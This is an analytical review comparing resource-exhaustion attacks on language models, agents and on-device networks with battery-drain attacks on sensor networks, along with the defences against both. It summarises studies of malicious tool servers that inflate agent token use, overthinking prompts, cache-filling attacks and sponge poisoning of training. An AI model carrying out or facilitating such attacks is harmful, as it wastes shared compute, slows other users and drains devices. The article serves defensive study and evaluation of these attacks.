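Memory often limits batch size before computing power does. When Chung and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on eight B200s, energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory. One H100 had room for only 64 simultaneous requests to the model GPT-OSS 120B. Two H100s had room for 2,048, because almost all of the second one's memory was available for caches. This reduced the lowest achievable energy by 68%.

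Long outputs raise energy use in two ways: they add tokens, and each token takes more energy. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 GPU for ordinary conversation and for science questions that needed reasoning. The reasoning responses were 11 times as long but used 23 times as much energy (2,192 joules instead of 95). The server could process 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning responses.

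By that measure, one user's long response takes the place of about four ordinary conversations on a full server. It also raises the energy used per token in the remaining conversations, without changing their token counts. In the same tests, each conversation token used 0.151 joules in a batch of 512 requests and 0.209 joules in a batch of 128, or 38% more.

Energy does not always rise faster than tokens, as these comparisons show:

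| Model and hardware | Change in the responses | Output tokens | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one H200, 16 requests at once | From 10 to 512 tokens | 51 times | 5 times |
| Qwen 3 32B, one B200, largest batch that fitted | From conversation to reasoning | 11 times | 23 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one H200, 16 requests at once | From 128 to 8,192 tokens | 64 times | 275 times |

At a fixed price per token, the charge for output would rise by the factor in the third column. In the first row, each request had a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, so reading it took most of the energy for a ten-token answer. In the last row, the growing cache more than quadrupled the energy per token.

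That last increase would probably be smaller on a commercial server. Vellaisamy and colleagues used the general-purpose Transformers library, mostly in its basic mode. With long prompts, a more efficient method of reading the cache cut energy per token by up to 52%. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that specialised serving programs, including vLLM, used 25% to 40% less energy per token than Transformers.

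The energy an attack uses depends as much on the number of other users as on the software. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100, giving it one maths problem at a time and allowing up to 1,024 reasoning tokens. Each request used 2,351 joules on average. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, used less energy to generate 7,035 tokens on a B200 that was handling 127 other requests. An attack that adds a thousand tokens therefore uses far more energy on a quiet server than on a busy one, but it is more likely to delay other users on the busy one.

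### A malicious tool server on eight accelerators

*Beyond Max Tokens* gives the most detailed hardware measurements of an attack on agents. Zhou and Zheng's group used vLLM to run each of six models on one machine with eight H200 GPUs, handling 25 queries at a time. Their malicious tool server increased energy use by about 100 to 560 times.

For Llama-3.3-70B on one benchmark, energy rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, a factor of 561, while output tokens rose by a factor of 315. For Mistral Large on the other benchmark, energy rose by a factor of 535 and output tokens by a factor of 658. Long conversations raise the energy per token because the cache is larger, while long answers lower it by spreading the fixed energy over more tokens. The study did not separate these effects. It also does not state how many queries each watt-hour total covers, so the ratios are more useful than the totals.

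These ratios compare the energy used to complete the tasks. The electricity bill of a server that stays on all day would rise much less. *The 1/W Law* projects that an H200, like an H100, draws about half as much power idle as under heavy load. If so, the same eight accelerators, left idle for as long as the attack lasted, would have used about half as much energy as the attack did. The energy used for a set of tasks can therefore rise 561-fold while the machine's total energy use only about doubles.

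The attack also used far more memory. Peak occupancy of the KV cache rose from below 1% in most harmless runs to between 35% and 74%. To see how this affected other users, Zhou and Zheng's group ran a fixed, harmless workload on the same machine at the same time. These are its speeds, in tokens per second, during tests on the ToolBench benchmark:

| Model | Alongside harmless queries | Alongside OverThink | Alongside the malicious tool server | Speed lost to the tool server |
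| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed-32B | 4,001 | 4,058 | 1,417 | 65% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 4,602 | 4,550 | 1,793 | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3,594 | 3,728 | 1,672 | 53% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 3,812 | 3,711 | 2,106 | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 2,898 | 2,724 | 1,716 | 41% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 3,753 | 3,189 | 2,324 | 38% |

Losses on the second benchmark were similar, from 35% to 66%. OverThink usually had little effect, though in one case it slowed the harmless workload by 20%.

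The slowdown is better explained by the malicious queries staying in the batch for tens of thousands of tokens, because long sequences slow every step. Zhou and Zheng's group attribute it to pressure on the cache and competition for the scheduler, but the cache never filled up, and Mistral Large, which had the highest peak occupancy at 73.9%, lost less speed than most of the other models.

An attack does more harm when it fills the cache. Under the Fill and Squeeze attack, other users waited at least 20 times as long for their first token. The smallest effect was in the test by Miao's group, where generation slowed by only about a quarter. The three tests used different servers and measured different kinds of delay, but they suggest that the harm rises sharply once memory runs out. An operator could therefore see only a gradual slowdown until shortly before the service becomes almost unusable.

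### Why one server does not stand for a fleet

In the tool server study, all 25 agent queries were malicious, and the harmless workload could not move to another machine. A large provider can distribute requests over many servers. If 25 such queries arrived at a service with 100 similar machines, three quarters of the machines would receive none. An attacker would need about 2,500 simultaneous queries to have the same effect on every machine. The tools in the study also returned prepared results immediately, whereas an agent waiting for a real tool frees its place in the batch for other requests.

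A provider's energy figures also cover more than a laboratory's. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) in May 2025. Active accelerators used 58% of this, the processors and memory of their host machines 25%, idle machines 10%, and cooling and other overheads 8%. Counting only the accelerators in Google's most efficient data centres, roughly as a laboratory test does, lowers the figure to 0.10 watt-hours.

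Conditions in a fleet also change quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year, mostly because of better models. Google moves models between machines as demand changes, and it may process prompts and outputs on separate accelerators. An attack that slows generation on one machine in a laboratory could have a larger or smaller effect on such a system.

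Google's median figure could stay the same during an attack. Google used a median because a few prompts, including some with very high token counts, use a disproportionate amount of energy. It calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If an attack made one prompt in a hundred use 100 times the average energy, the assistant's total energy use would roughly double, but the median would not change if those prompts went to models already ranked above the middle one. No large provider appears to have published measurements of how an attack affects its fleet.

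### Models that run on a battery

The comparison with sensor networks should be most literal when the model runs on a battery-powered device. All the energy an attack uses comes from the device's own battery, and because the device usually has only one user, the attack doesn't slow down other people's requests in the same batch.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested such an attack on phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023). They tampered with the training of small image classifiers so that the phone's chip had fewer zeros to skip. They then ran each classifier continuously for about half an hour, with the phone in flight mode and its screen dimmed.

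The next table shows the study's results for a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a recent chip at the time. The last column is the average power, calculated from the study's current and voltage readings, multiplied by the running time.

| Classifier | Battery used | Energy implied by the readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 16% | 15.9 kJ |
| Weakly poisoned | 17% | 16.0 kJ |
| More strongly poisoned | 20% | 15.0 kJ |
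| Most strongly poisoned | 21% | 16.3 kJ |

The strongest attack increased the drain by nearly a third, judging by the battery level. The energy readings show an increase of only about 2%, because the poisoned model drew more power but finished sooner. The battery figure may be less reliable, since a phone estimates its battery percentage. The study does not reconcile the two results.

On a phone with an older chip, the drain rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, and Wang and Huang's group drew no firm conclusion. They suggest that newer chips are more vulnerable because they rely more on skipping zeros. That would be an unusual weakness, because the attacker would be removing the energy savings that the feature provides in normal use. The trickle timer in RPL can be attacked in the same way.

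An image classifier makes one pass through the network for each picture, so an attack can make that pass less efficient but cannot add more passes. A language model makes a pass for every token, so its energy use can grow much further. This may explain why battery drain rose so much more in the mobile translation test, by over 30 times.

*From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) measured baseline energy use for Gemma 3 12B, a larger model that can describe images, on a Jetson, a small computer board used in robots and cameras. One answer of 256 tokens used 943 joules, so a 50 watt-hour battery could power at most 191 answers. The study calculated this number without running down a battery, and it did not test an attack.

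If an attack multiplied the energy per answer by 2.9, as verbose images did for InstructBLIP, the same battery would last for about 66 answers. Whether that factor would apply to this model is unknown.

The Jetson board used about 3.7 joules per token. That is roughly 12 to 24 times as much as the B200 used with the largest batches that fitted, even though the B200 was running Qwen 3 32B, a model more than twice the size of the board's. Part of the gap arises because the Jetson figure includes image processing and the power of the whole board. But the board also can't spread its energy use across a large batch of users, so each token that an attack adds takes a lot of energy.

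### Chips that rest between signals

Neuromorphic chips save energy more like a sensor node does. They run spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate through brief on-or-off signals called spikes. When no spikes arrive, the chip does almost no work. An attacker can try to make the network produce more spikes without changing its answer, somewhat as false control messages make an otherwise quiet radio transmit.

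*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, posted in July 2026, tested this on networks for recognising handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. Changes tailored to each input increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times, and the network still gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. But finding the changes for one gesture took about four minutes on a data-centre accelerator, and the gesture lasted less than two seconds, so an attacker could not tailor changes this way to a live camera feed.

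A single fixed change, applied to every input, would be more practical, but it multiplied operations by only 1.09 to 1.24. It also lowered accuracy on spoken digits from 76% to 66%, which a user might notice. Gestures had the smallest ratio, 1.09, but the largest added energy, about 0.8 millijoules per gesture. For spoken digits, the ratio was 1.24 and the added energy only 0.014 millijoules.

All of these energy figures are estimates. The study counted operations in software and multiplied them by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy per operation for Intel's Loihi 1 chip. This leaves out the power the chip draws regardless of activity, so the real percentage increase in total power would be smaller. Pu and Groves similarly left idle listening out of their radio simulation.

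The phone and translation tests measured battery drain over a limited run, the Jetson study measured power without an attack, and the spiking-network study measured neither power nor drain. None ran a battery from full to empty under attack. None tested a robot, whose motors would also draw on the battery and reduce the model's share of the drain.

### The radio and the processor

A sensor node uses most of its energy on the radio, while a device with a local language model uses most of its energy on arithmetic and on moving the model's weights and cache through memory. While the Jetson processed an image, its graphics processor drew 29.7 watts and its main processor and related circuits drew 8.1 watts, compared with 0.065 watts for a Tmote Sky with its radio receiving. The 943 joules the Jetson used for one answer would keep the Tmote Sky receiving for about four hours.

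An attack on a local model can therefore drain the battery much faster. At the combined 37.8 watts, a 50 watt-hour battery would last about 80 minutes, compared with 5.8 days for a Tmote Sky that never sleeps. As with a radio, how much of the drain the attack causes depends on normal use. A camera that already analyses every frame would run down nearly as fast without an attacker, whereas a device that answers ten questions a day normally leaves most of its battery unused.

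The two kinds of device also differ in how far the drain spreads. In an RPL network, a false version number or a failed relay makes other nodes spend energy too. Extra computation on a phone or a Jetson drains only that device, unless its output prompts other devices to act. GateDrain combines the two patterns by making a device send more of its inputs to a larger model in the cloud. The device would use extra energy on its radio, and the extra computation would move to an accelerator that other people share.

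## Do the defences carry over?

The simplest defences for both IoT networks and language models limit how often a component may respond. For RPL, a common recommendation is to let inconsistencies in data packets reset a node's trickle timer at most 20 times an hour. With the timer from Levis and colleagues' example, a node that resets at that rate, once every three minutes, sends up to about 200 control messages an hour. Without a limit, an attacker who kept the timer at its shortest interval could make the node send about 36,000. The limit therefore cuts the worst case by more than 99%, but 200 messages is still more than a node in a stable network sends in two weeks.

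Once a node has used up its resets, it reacts slowly to real faults as well. A fixed limit is also hard to choose, because a network with poor links needs more resets than one with good ones. *TRAIL* (Perrey, Landsmann and colleagues, 2013) mentions an alternative in which nodes adapt to current network conditions.

Vasserman and Hopper are sceptical of rate limits in general. An attacker will send as much as the limit allows, so the limit determines how long the batteries last. It also penalises an honest node that sends urgent data in short bursts, even if that node sends little over its lifetime.

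Limits on agents can also interrupt bursts of legitimate work. Zhang and Xia's group tested limits on input size, input growth between calls, the number of tool steps and total cost. The software that runs the agent checks all four before each new call to the model. A limit of five tool steps in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed eight to 12 steps. A revised rule, which enforces the step limit only when the retained text is also growing, interrupted none of them.

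Together, the four limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three levels of strictness. With the revised step rule, the growth limit triggered first in 40 attacks and the input-size limit triggered first in the other, so these recordings do not show what the step limit adds. In live tests, the host's limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

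The growth limit raised a false alarm in two of 1,050 harmless runs. A plain ceiling of 20,000 input tokens raised none and also stopped the six attacks in one comparison, but it acted later. About 26% of the attack had gone through by then, compared with 5% under a version of the growth limit adjusted to remove the two false alarms.

### Counting by neighbour, user or tool

A limit on a whole device or account protects the resource, but one heavy user can consume the entire allowance. Counting each user's usage separately avoids this if the defender can tell the users apart.

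In the defence that Pu and Groves designed against packet floods, each node counts the packets it receives from each neighbour over a period of, for example, 100 seconds. It then computes a threshold:

*T* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*r*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*

where *r* is the number of packets from a neighbour and *w* is a weight that shrinks as that neighbour collects warnings. Any neighbour above the threshold gets another warning. After a set number of warnings, the node tells the nodes around it to refuse that neighbour's packets.

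In simulations, the detection rate exceeded 85% at the highest attack rate, and the network used much less energy than an undefended one. Isolation was slow, though. In one run, a malicious node began sending at about 500 seconds and stayed in the network until about 2,700 seconds.

The published formula also seems too strict. In Pu and Groves's example, three neighbours send 5, 15 and 4 packets, and the threshold is 4.4. The neighbour that sent 15 is malicious, but the honest one that sent 5 is over the threshold too. Each neighbour starts with one warning, so the weights are always below one and the threshold is below the ordinary average. If three honest neighbours each sent 5 packets, the threshold would be 3.3 and all three would get warnings. Pu and Groves do not report a false alarm rate.

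Counting packets by neighbour can also misidentify the attacker, because an honest relay that forwards the attacker's packets looks just as busy to the next node. Per-user accounting for language models has a similar weakness. When an agent reads a document with a planted problem, the extra tokens are counted against the user who asked the question.

Some defences for model servers also look for unusual resource use. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues describe PD³F, which scores requests by running time, memory, processor use and the lengths of input and output. It uses the scores to schedule requests and makes the end marker more likely in responses that seem maliciously long. Under attack, it raised the throughput of legitimate users by up to 500% and detected more than 99% of attacks of three kinds. They warn that PD³F may misclassify honest requests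 that need a lot of computation, such as long programming tasks. Pu and Groves's defence has the same problem, because both defences treat using more than others as evidence of an attack.

Another defence in the survey, RecurrentDetector, looks instead for repetition in the model's internal state, and stops a response when that state nearly matches an earlier one. It was right in 95% of cases and added only 0.36 milliseconds of delay, but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless responses. A service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would cut off about 2,600 of them. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a customer of a commercial service cannot add it.

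A leaky bucket can protect a battery without comparing users. Each request adds one to a counter that drains at a steady rate, and the device refuses requests while the counter is full. This allows short bursts but limits the total. If the counter holds *b* requests and drains *r* per hour, the device answers at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* hours.

Suppose a Tmote Sky would normally last about 490 days, and each answer keeps its radio on for an extra tenth of a second. With a bucket that drains one request a minute, even a constant attack would shorten its battery life only to about 430 days. Honest users could still ask for several readings at once, but during an attack they would have to compete for places in the bucket.

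For a language model, the bucket has to count tokens or money instead of requests. The operator knows a call's final amount only after the response, so the last call can overshoot the limit, as with the spending caps described earlier.

### What authentication can prove

Authentication checks whether a message comes from someone entitled to send it. VeRA, an RPL defence that Perrey and colleagues analyse, uses it to stop false version numbers. The root starts with a secret random number and repeatedly applies a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It signs and publishes the last value, then with each new version reveals the value one step further back in the chain. For the *i*-th version, a node applies the function *i* times to the revealed value and checks that the result equals the published one. Other nodes cannot announce a new version because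 they cannot work out the next value in advance.

VeRA uses similar chains for ranks. A node can compute values for positions further from the root than its own, but not for positions closer to the root than its parent's. Perrey and colleagues showed that this protection was incomplete. They proposed repairs and a different method called TRAIL.

In TRAIL, a node tests its route by sending a random number up to the root. The node's parent adds its own rank, and each node along the way checks that the ranks are in the right order. The root adds the current version number, signs the message and returns it. If the signed reply arrives, no honest node on the route has seen a false rank.

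The simple version requires a separate message and signature for every node, so its total overhead grows with the network. A second version combines all the tests into one message, which the root signs once. It stores the random numbers in a compressed form that can occasionally produce a false match. TRAIL assumes that attackers cannot communicate through a private channel, and it treats a group of adjacent malicious nodes as a single attacker.

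VeRA and TRAIL can catch an insider that makes a false claim, but not one that sends too many ordinary packets, because such a node has a valid identity and a correct rank. Vasserman and Hopper found the same gap in other secure routing protocols. Those protocols check that a route exists, so they miss attacks that use existing routes that waste energy.

Vetting a tool before an agent may use it has a similar limit. It can establish who published the tool and what functions it offers, and MCP also recommends checking that a tool's results have the declared format. But all the attacks in Zhang and Xia's study used results that were in a valid format and plausible for the task. The tool in the OverServe attack even reported the state of a background process accurately. A defender therefore has to examine how much work a tool causes as well as whether its messages are genuine.

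Few tool developers seem to build in such controls. Zhang and Xia's group scanned the code of 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software, collected up to March 2026. They looked for limits on tokens, request rates, repeated steps and spending. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) had any of these limits, 67 of those had only one kind, and none had all four.

The scan searched for patterns in code, so it could have missed limits that operators set elsewhere. It also did not cover hosts, although the same study argues that the host should enforce the limits. Only the host has information on the task, the budget and whether the agent is about to make another call. The result therefore shows that hosts can seldom rely on a tool to limit itself, but not how many agents run without limits.

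### Progress for a packet

A check on progress can catch wasteful behaviour even when every message is genuine. RPL has a weak form of this check, since a packet travelling to the root should always move to a lower rank. Vasserman and Hopper developed a stronger one for a protocol by Parno and colleagues, in which the nodes first organise themselves into a tree. Each node gets an address from its place in the tree and learns the addresses of all the others, so it can work out which of two nodes is closer to a packet's destination.

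In the original protocol, an honest node forwards each packet to a node closer to the destination but cannot tell where the packet has been. Vasserman and Hopper's version adds a record of the route to each packet. Every node that forwards the packet signs the record, and the signatures are built so that nobody can remove an earlier entry. The next node checks the record and drops the packet if any step led away from the destination.

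This limits the damage because a packet that starts *d* steps from its destination can make at most *d* hops if every hop brings it at least one step closer. Vasserman and Hopper also prove that a packet passing through at least one honest node makes the same number of hops as it would with no attacker.

The proof compares two runs of the same network, one with malicious nodes and one without. Suppose the packet reaches an honest node after more hops in the run with malicious nodes. The protocol always chooses the same next hop, so a malicious node must have sent the packet backwards. Either an honest node then ignored a bad step in the record, or somebody removed or forged a signature. The first is impossible by the definition of an honest node, and the second would require breaking the signature scheme.

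Honest nodes use extra energy on every packet to provide this guarantee. On nodes with special hardware for signatures, Vasserman and Hopper estimate that the extra energy equals that of sending 90 more bytes. That adds about 18% to the energy needed for a 512-byte packet, but a 12-byte packet needs 8.5 times as much energy. Without the special hardware, they estimate that energy use would rise by a factor of two to four.

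They consider the overhead worthwhile even when only a few nodes are malicious. Their figures suggest that this depends on how much those nodes send. In their simulations, a stretched route used 2.67 times the normal energy on average. At that rate, an attacker would have to send about one in ten of the network's packets before the attack wasted more energy than an 18% overhead. In the worst case they measured, 10.5 times the normal energy, about one packet in 50 would be enough. This comparison is rough because they measured those attacks on a different protocol.

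The strict rule can also block legitimate traffic. When a link fails, the only remaining route may lead away from the destination for a few hops, so Vasserman and Hopper suggest allowing each packet a fixed amount of backward movement. Their design does not fully prevent attacks during the initial phase, when the nodes are still building the tree and have no agreed distances to check. They propose keeping that phase short and ignoring setup messages at other times, which is a form of rate limit.

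### Progress for an agent

Zhang and Xia's group applied a similar idea to an agent's budget. Each of their 24 test tasks had ten milestones. The agent could spend 10 cents at first, 13 cents after the seventh milestone and 16 cents after the tenth. The host checked the milestones itself rather than relying on reports from the model or a tool.

The agent solved 22 tasks under the progress rule and 13 under a fixed cap of 10 cents. The cost per solved task was also lower under the progress rule, about 12 cents instead of 18, because the fixed cap stopped many tasks after money had already been spent on them.

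The comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of a larger budget. A fixed cap of 13 or 16 cents might have let the agent solve just as many tasks, but the study didn't test one. The progress rule should have an advantage under attack, because it would stop a session that reaches no milestones at about 10 cents, whereas a fixed cap of 16 cents would let the session spend 60% more. The 24 tasks included no attacks, so this advantage is untested.

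The order of the runs also affected the results under the fixed cap. The agent solved four of 12 tasks when that run came first and nine when it came second, probably because the second run could reuse cached text at a lower price. Under the progress rule, it solved 11 in either position. All of these runs used one model, Mistral Small 4. In a smaller test with another model, the agent completed nine of 12 tasks and the progress rule interrupted none.

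| | Packet | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | An address written in the packet | An answer the researchers already knew |
| Measure of progress | Distance in a tree that every node knows | Milestones that the host can verify |
| When progress matters | At every hop | After the seventh and tenth milestones |
| What happens without progress | The next honest node drops the packet | The agent stops when its current budget runs out |
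| Evidence | A proof, under stated assumptions | Tests on 24 tasks with one model and 12 with another |
| Cost to honest users | Extra energy for every packet | Somebody has to define milestones for each task |

Progress is easy to define for a packet because its destination is known and a node can compute the remaining distance without delivering it. In an open-ended task, nobody knows the answer in advance, so nobody can measure the distance to it. An agent looking for the cause of a fault may test four explanations and reject them all. It has made progress, because fewer possibilities remain, but a simple check would not detect it. Another agent may produce a convincing but wrong explanation that leads it further from the real cause.

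Zhang and Xia's group avoided this difficulty by using tasks with exact answers. Their rule would suit routine work, such as collecting ten known records, better than research or debugging. Some open-ended tasks can be partly checked, for instance by whether a program passes more of its tests than before. But a useful change can make some tests fail for a while, just as a packet may have to move backwards around a broken link. Vasserman and Hopper allow some backward hops, and the agent's first 10 cents serve much the same purpose, since the agent can spend them before achieving anything.

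The two conditions also limit resource use differently. Each hop uses roughly the same amount of energy, so a limit on hops is nearly a limit on energy. An agent's work between two milestones can use almost any amount of compute, so the budget is what limits its use, and progress only determines whether the agent gets a larger one.

### Keeping, dropping and compressing history

Vasserman and Hopper add a history to a packet so that the next node can check the packet's progress. An agent already carries its history, and rereading it takes a large part of the compute, so Zhang and Xia's group tested whether the host could shorten the history without making the agent fail.

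Deleting earlier tool results saved money but made most tasks fail when each step supplied a fact that the agent needed later. The group also tested having the host replace the earlier results with short summaries of facts, which it produced by fixed rules, without another call to a model.

Using summaries, the agent solved 10 of the 12 tasks of this kind with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as with the full history. Keeping the full history cost 29% more with one provider and 33% more with the other.

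These sessions were very cheap, and the typical saving was about a hundredth of a cent. The percentages may not hold for longer sessions. The tasks were also well suited to summaries, because each step supplied one distinct record. Fixed rules would be harder to write for a long error log in which any line might matter.

### Defences that a battery doesn't allow

Some remedies for attacks that make language models do extra work have no close equivalent in sensor networks. For example, a provider can refund a charge, although a refund doesn't restore the time a user lost or complete the work an agent left unfinished.

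Caching makes repeated input cheaper, but the saving varies between providers. In 20 sessions with each of two providers, Zhang and Xia's group found that caching cut costs by 50% with one and by less than 1% with the other. The attacked sessions still cost at least 16 times as much as the input of their first call. Caching also made harmless sessions cheaper, so it did not help the host tell them from attacks. A sensor node can reuse a stored reading instead of taking a new one, but its radio still has to send the reply.

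An operator can also move work to a cheaper model. At the Anthropic prices given earlier, output from Haiku 4.5 costs a quarter as much as output from Opus 5.5. Honest users may get worse answers, and the cheaper model may need more steps. The nearest equivalent in a sensor network is to route traffic through nodes with more energy left, which spreads the drain but does not reduce the energy each transmission uses.

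Zhang and colleagues' survey found that most existing methods for shortening a model's output were designed to save money in ordinary use, not to resist attacks. One method reduced the number of tokens by 30% to 40%. If it worked equally well on a response that an attack had made ten times as long, the response would still be six or seven times the normal length. The survey found few defences designed specifically for reasoning models that fail to stop, and hardly any against overthinking in agents. Later tests by Zhang and Xia's group begin to fill the gap for agents, but they focus on malicious tool results and do not cover attacks that fill an agent's disk or spread between agents.
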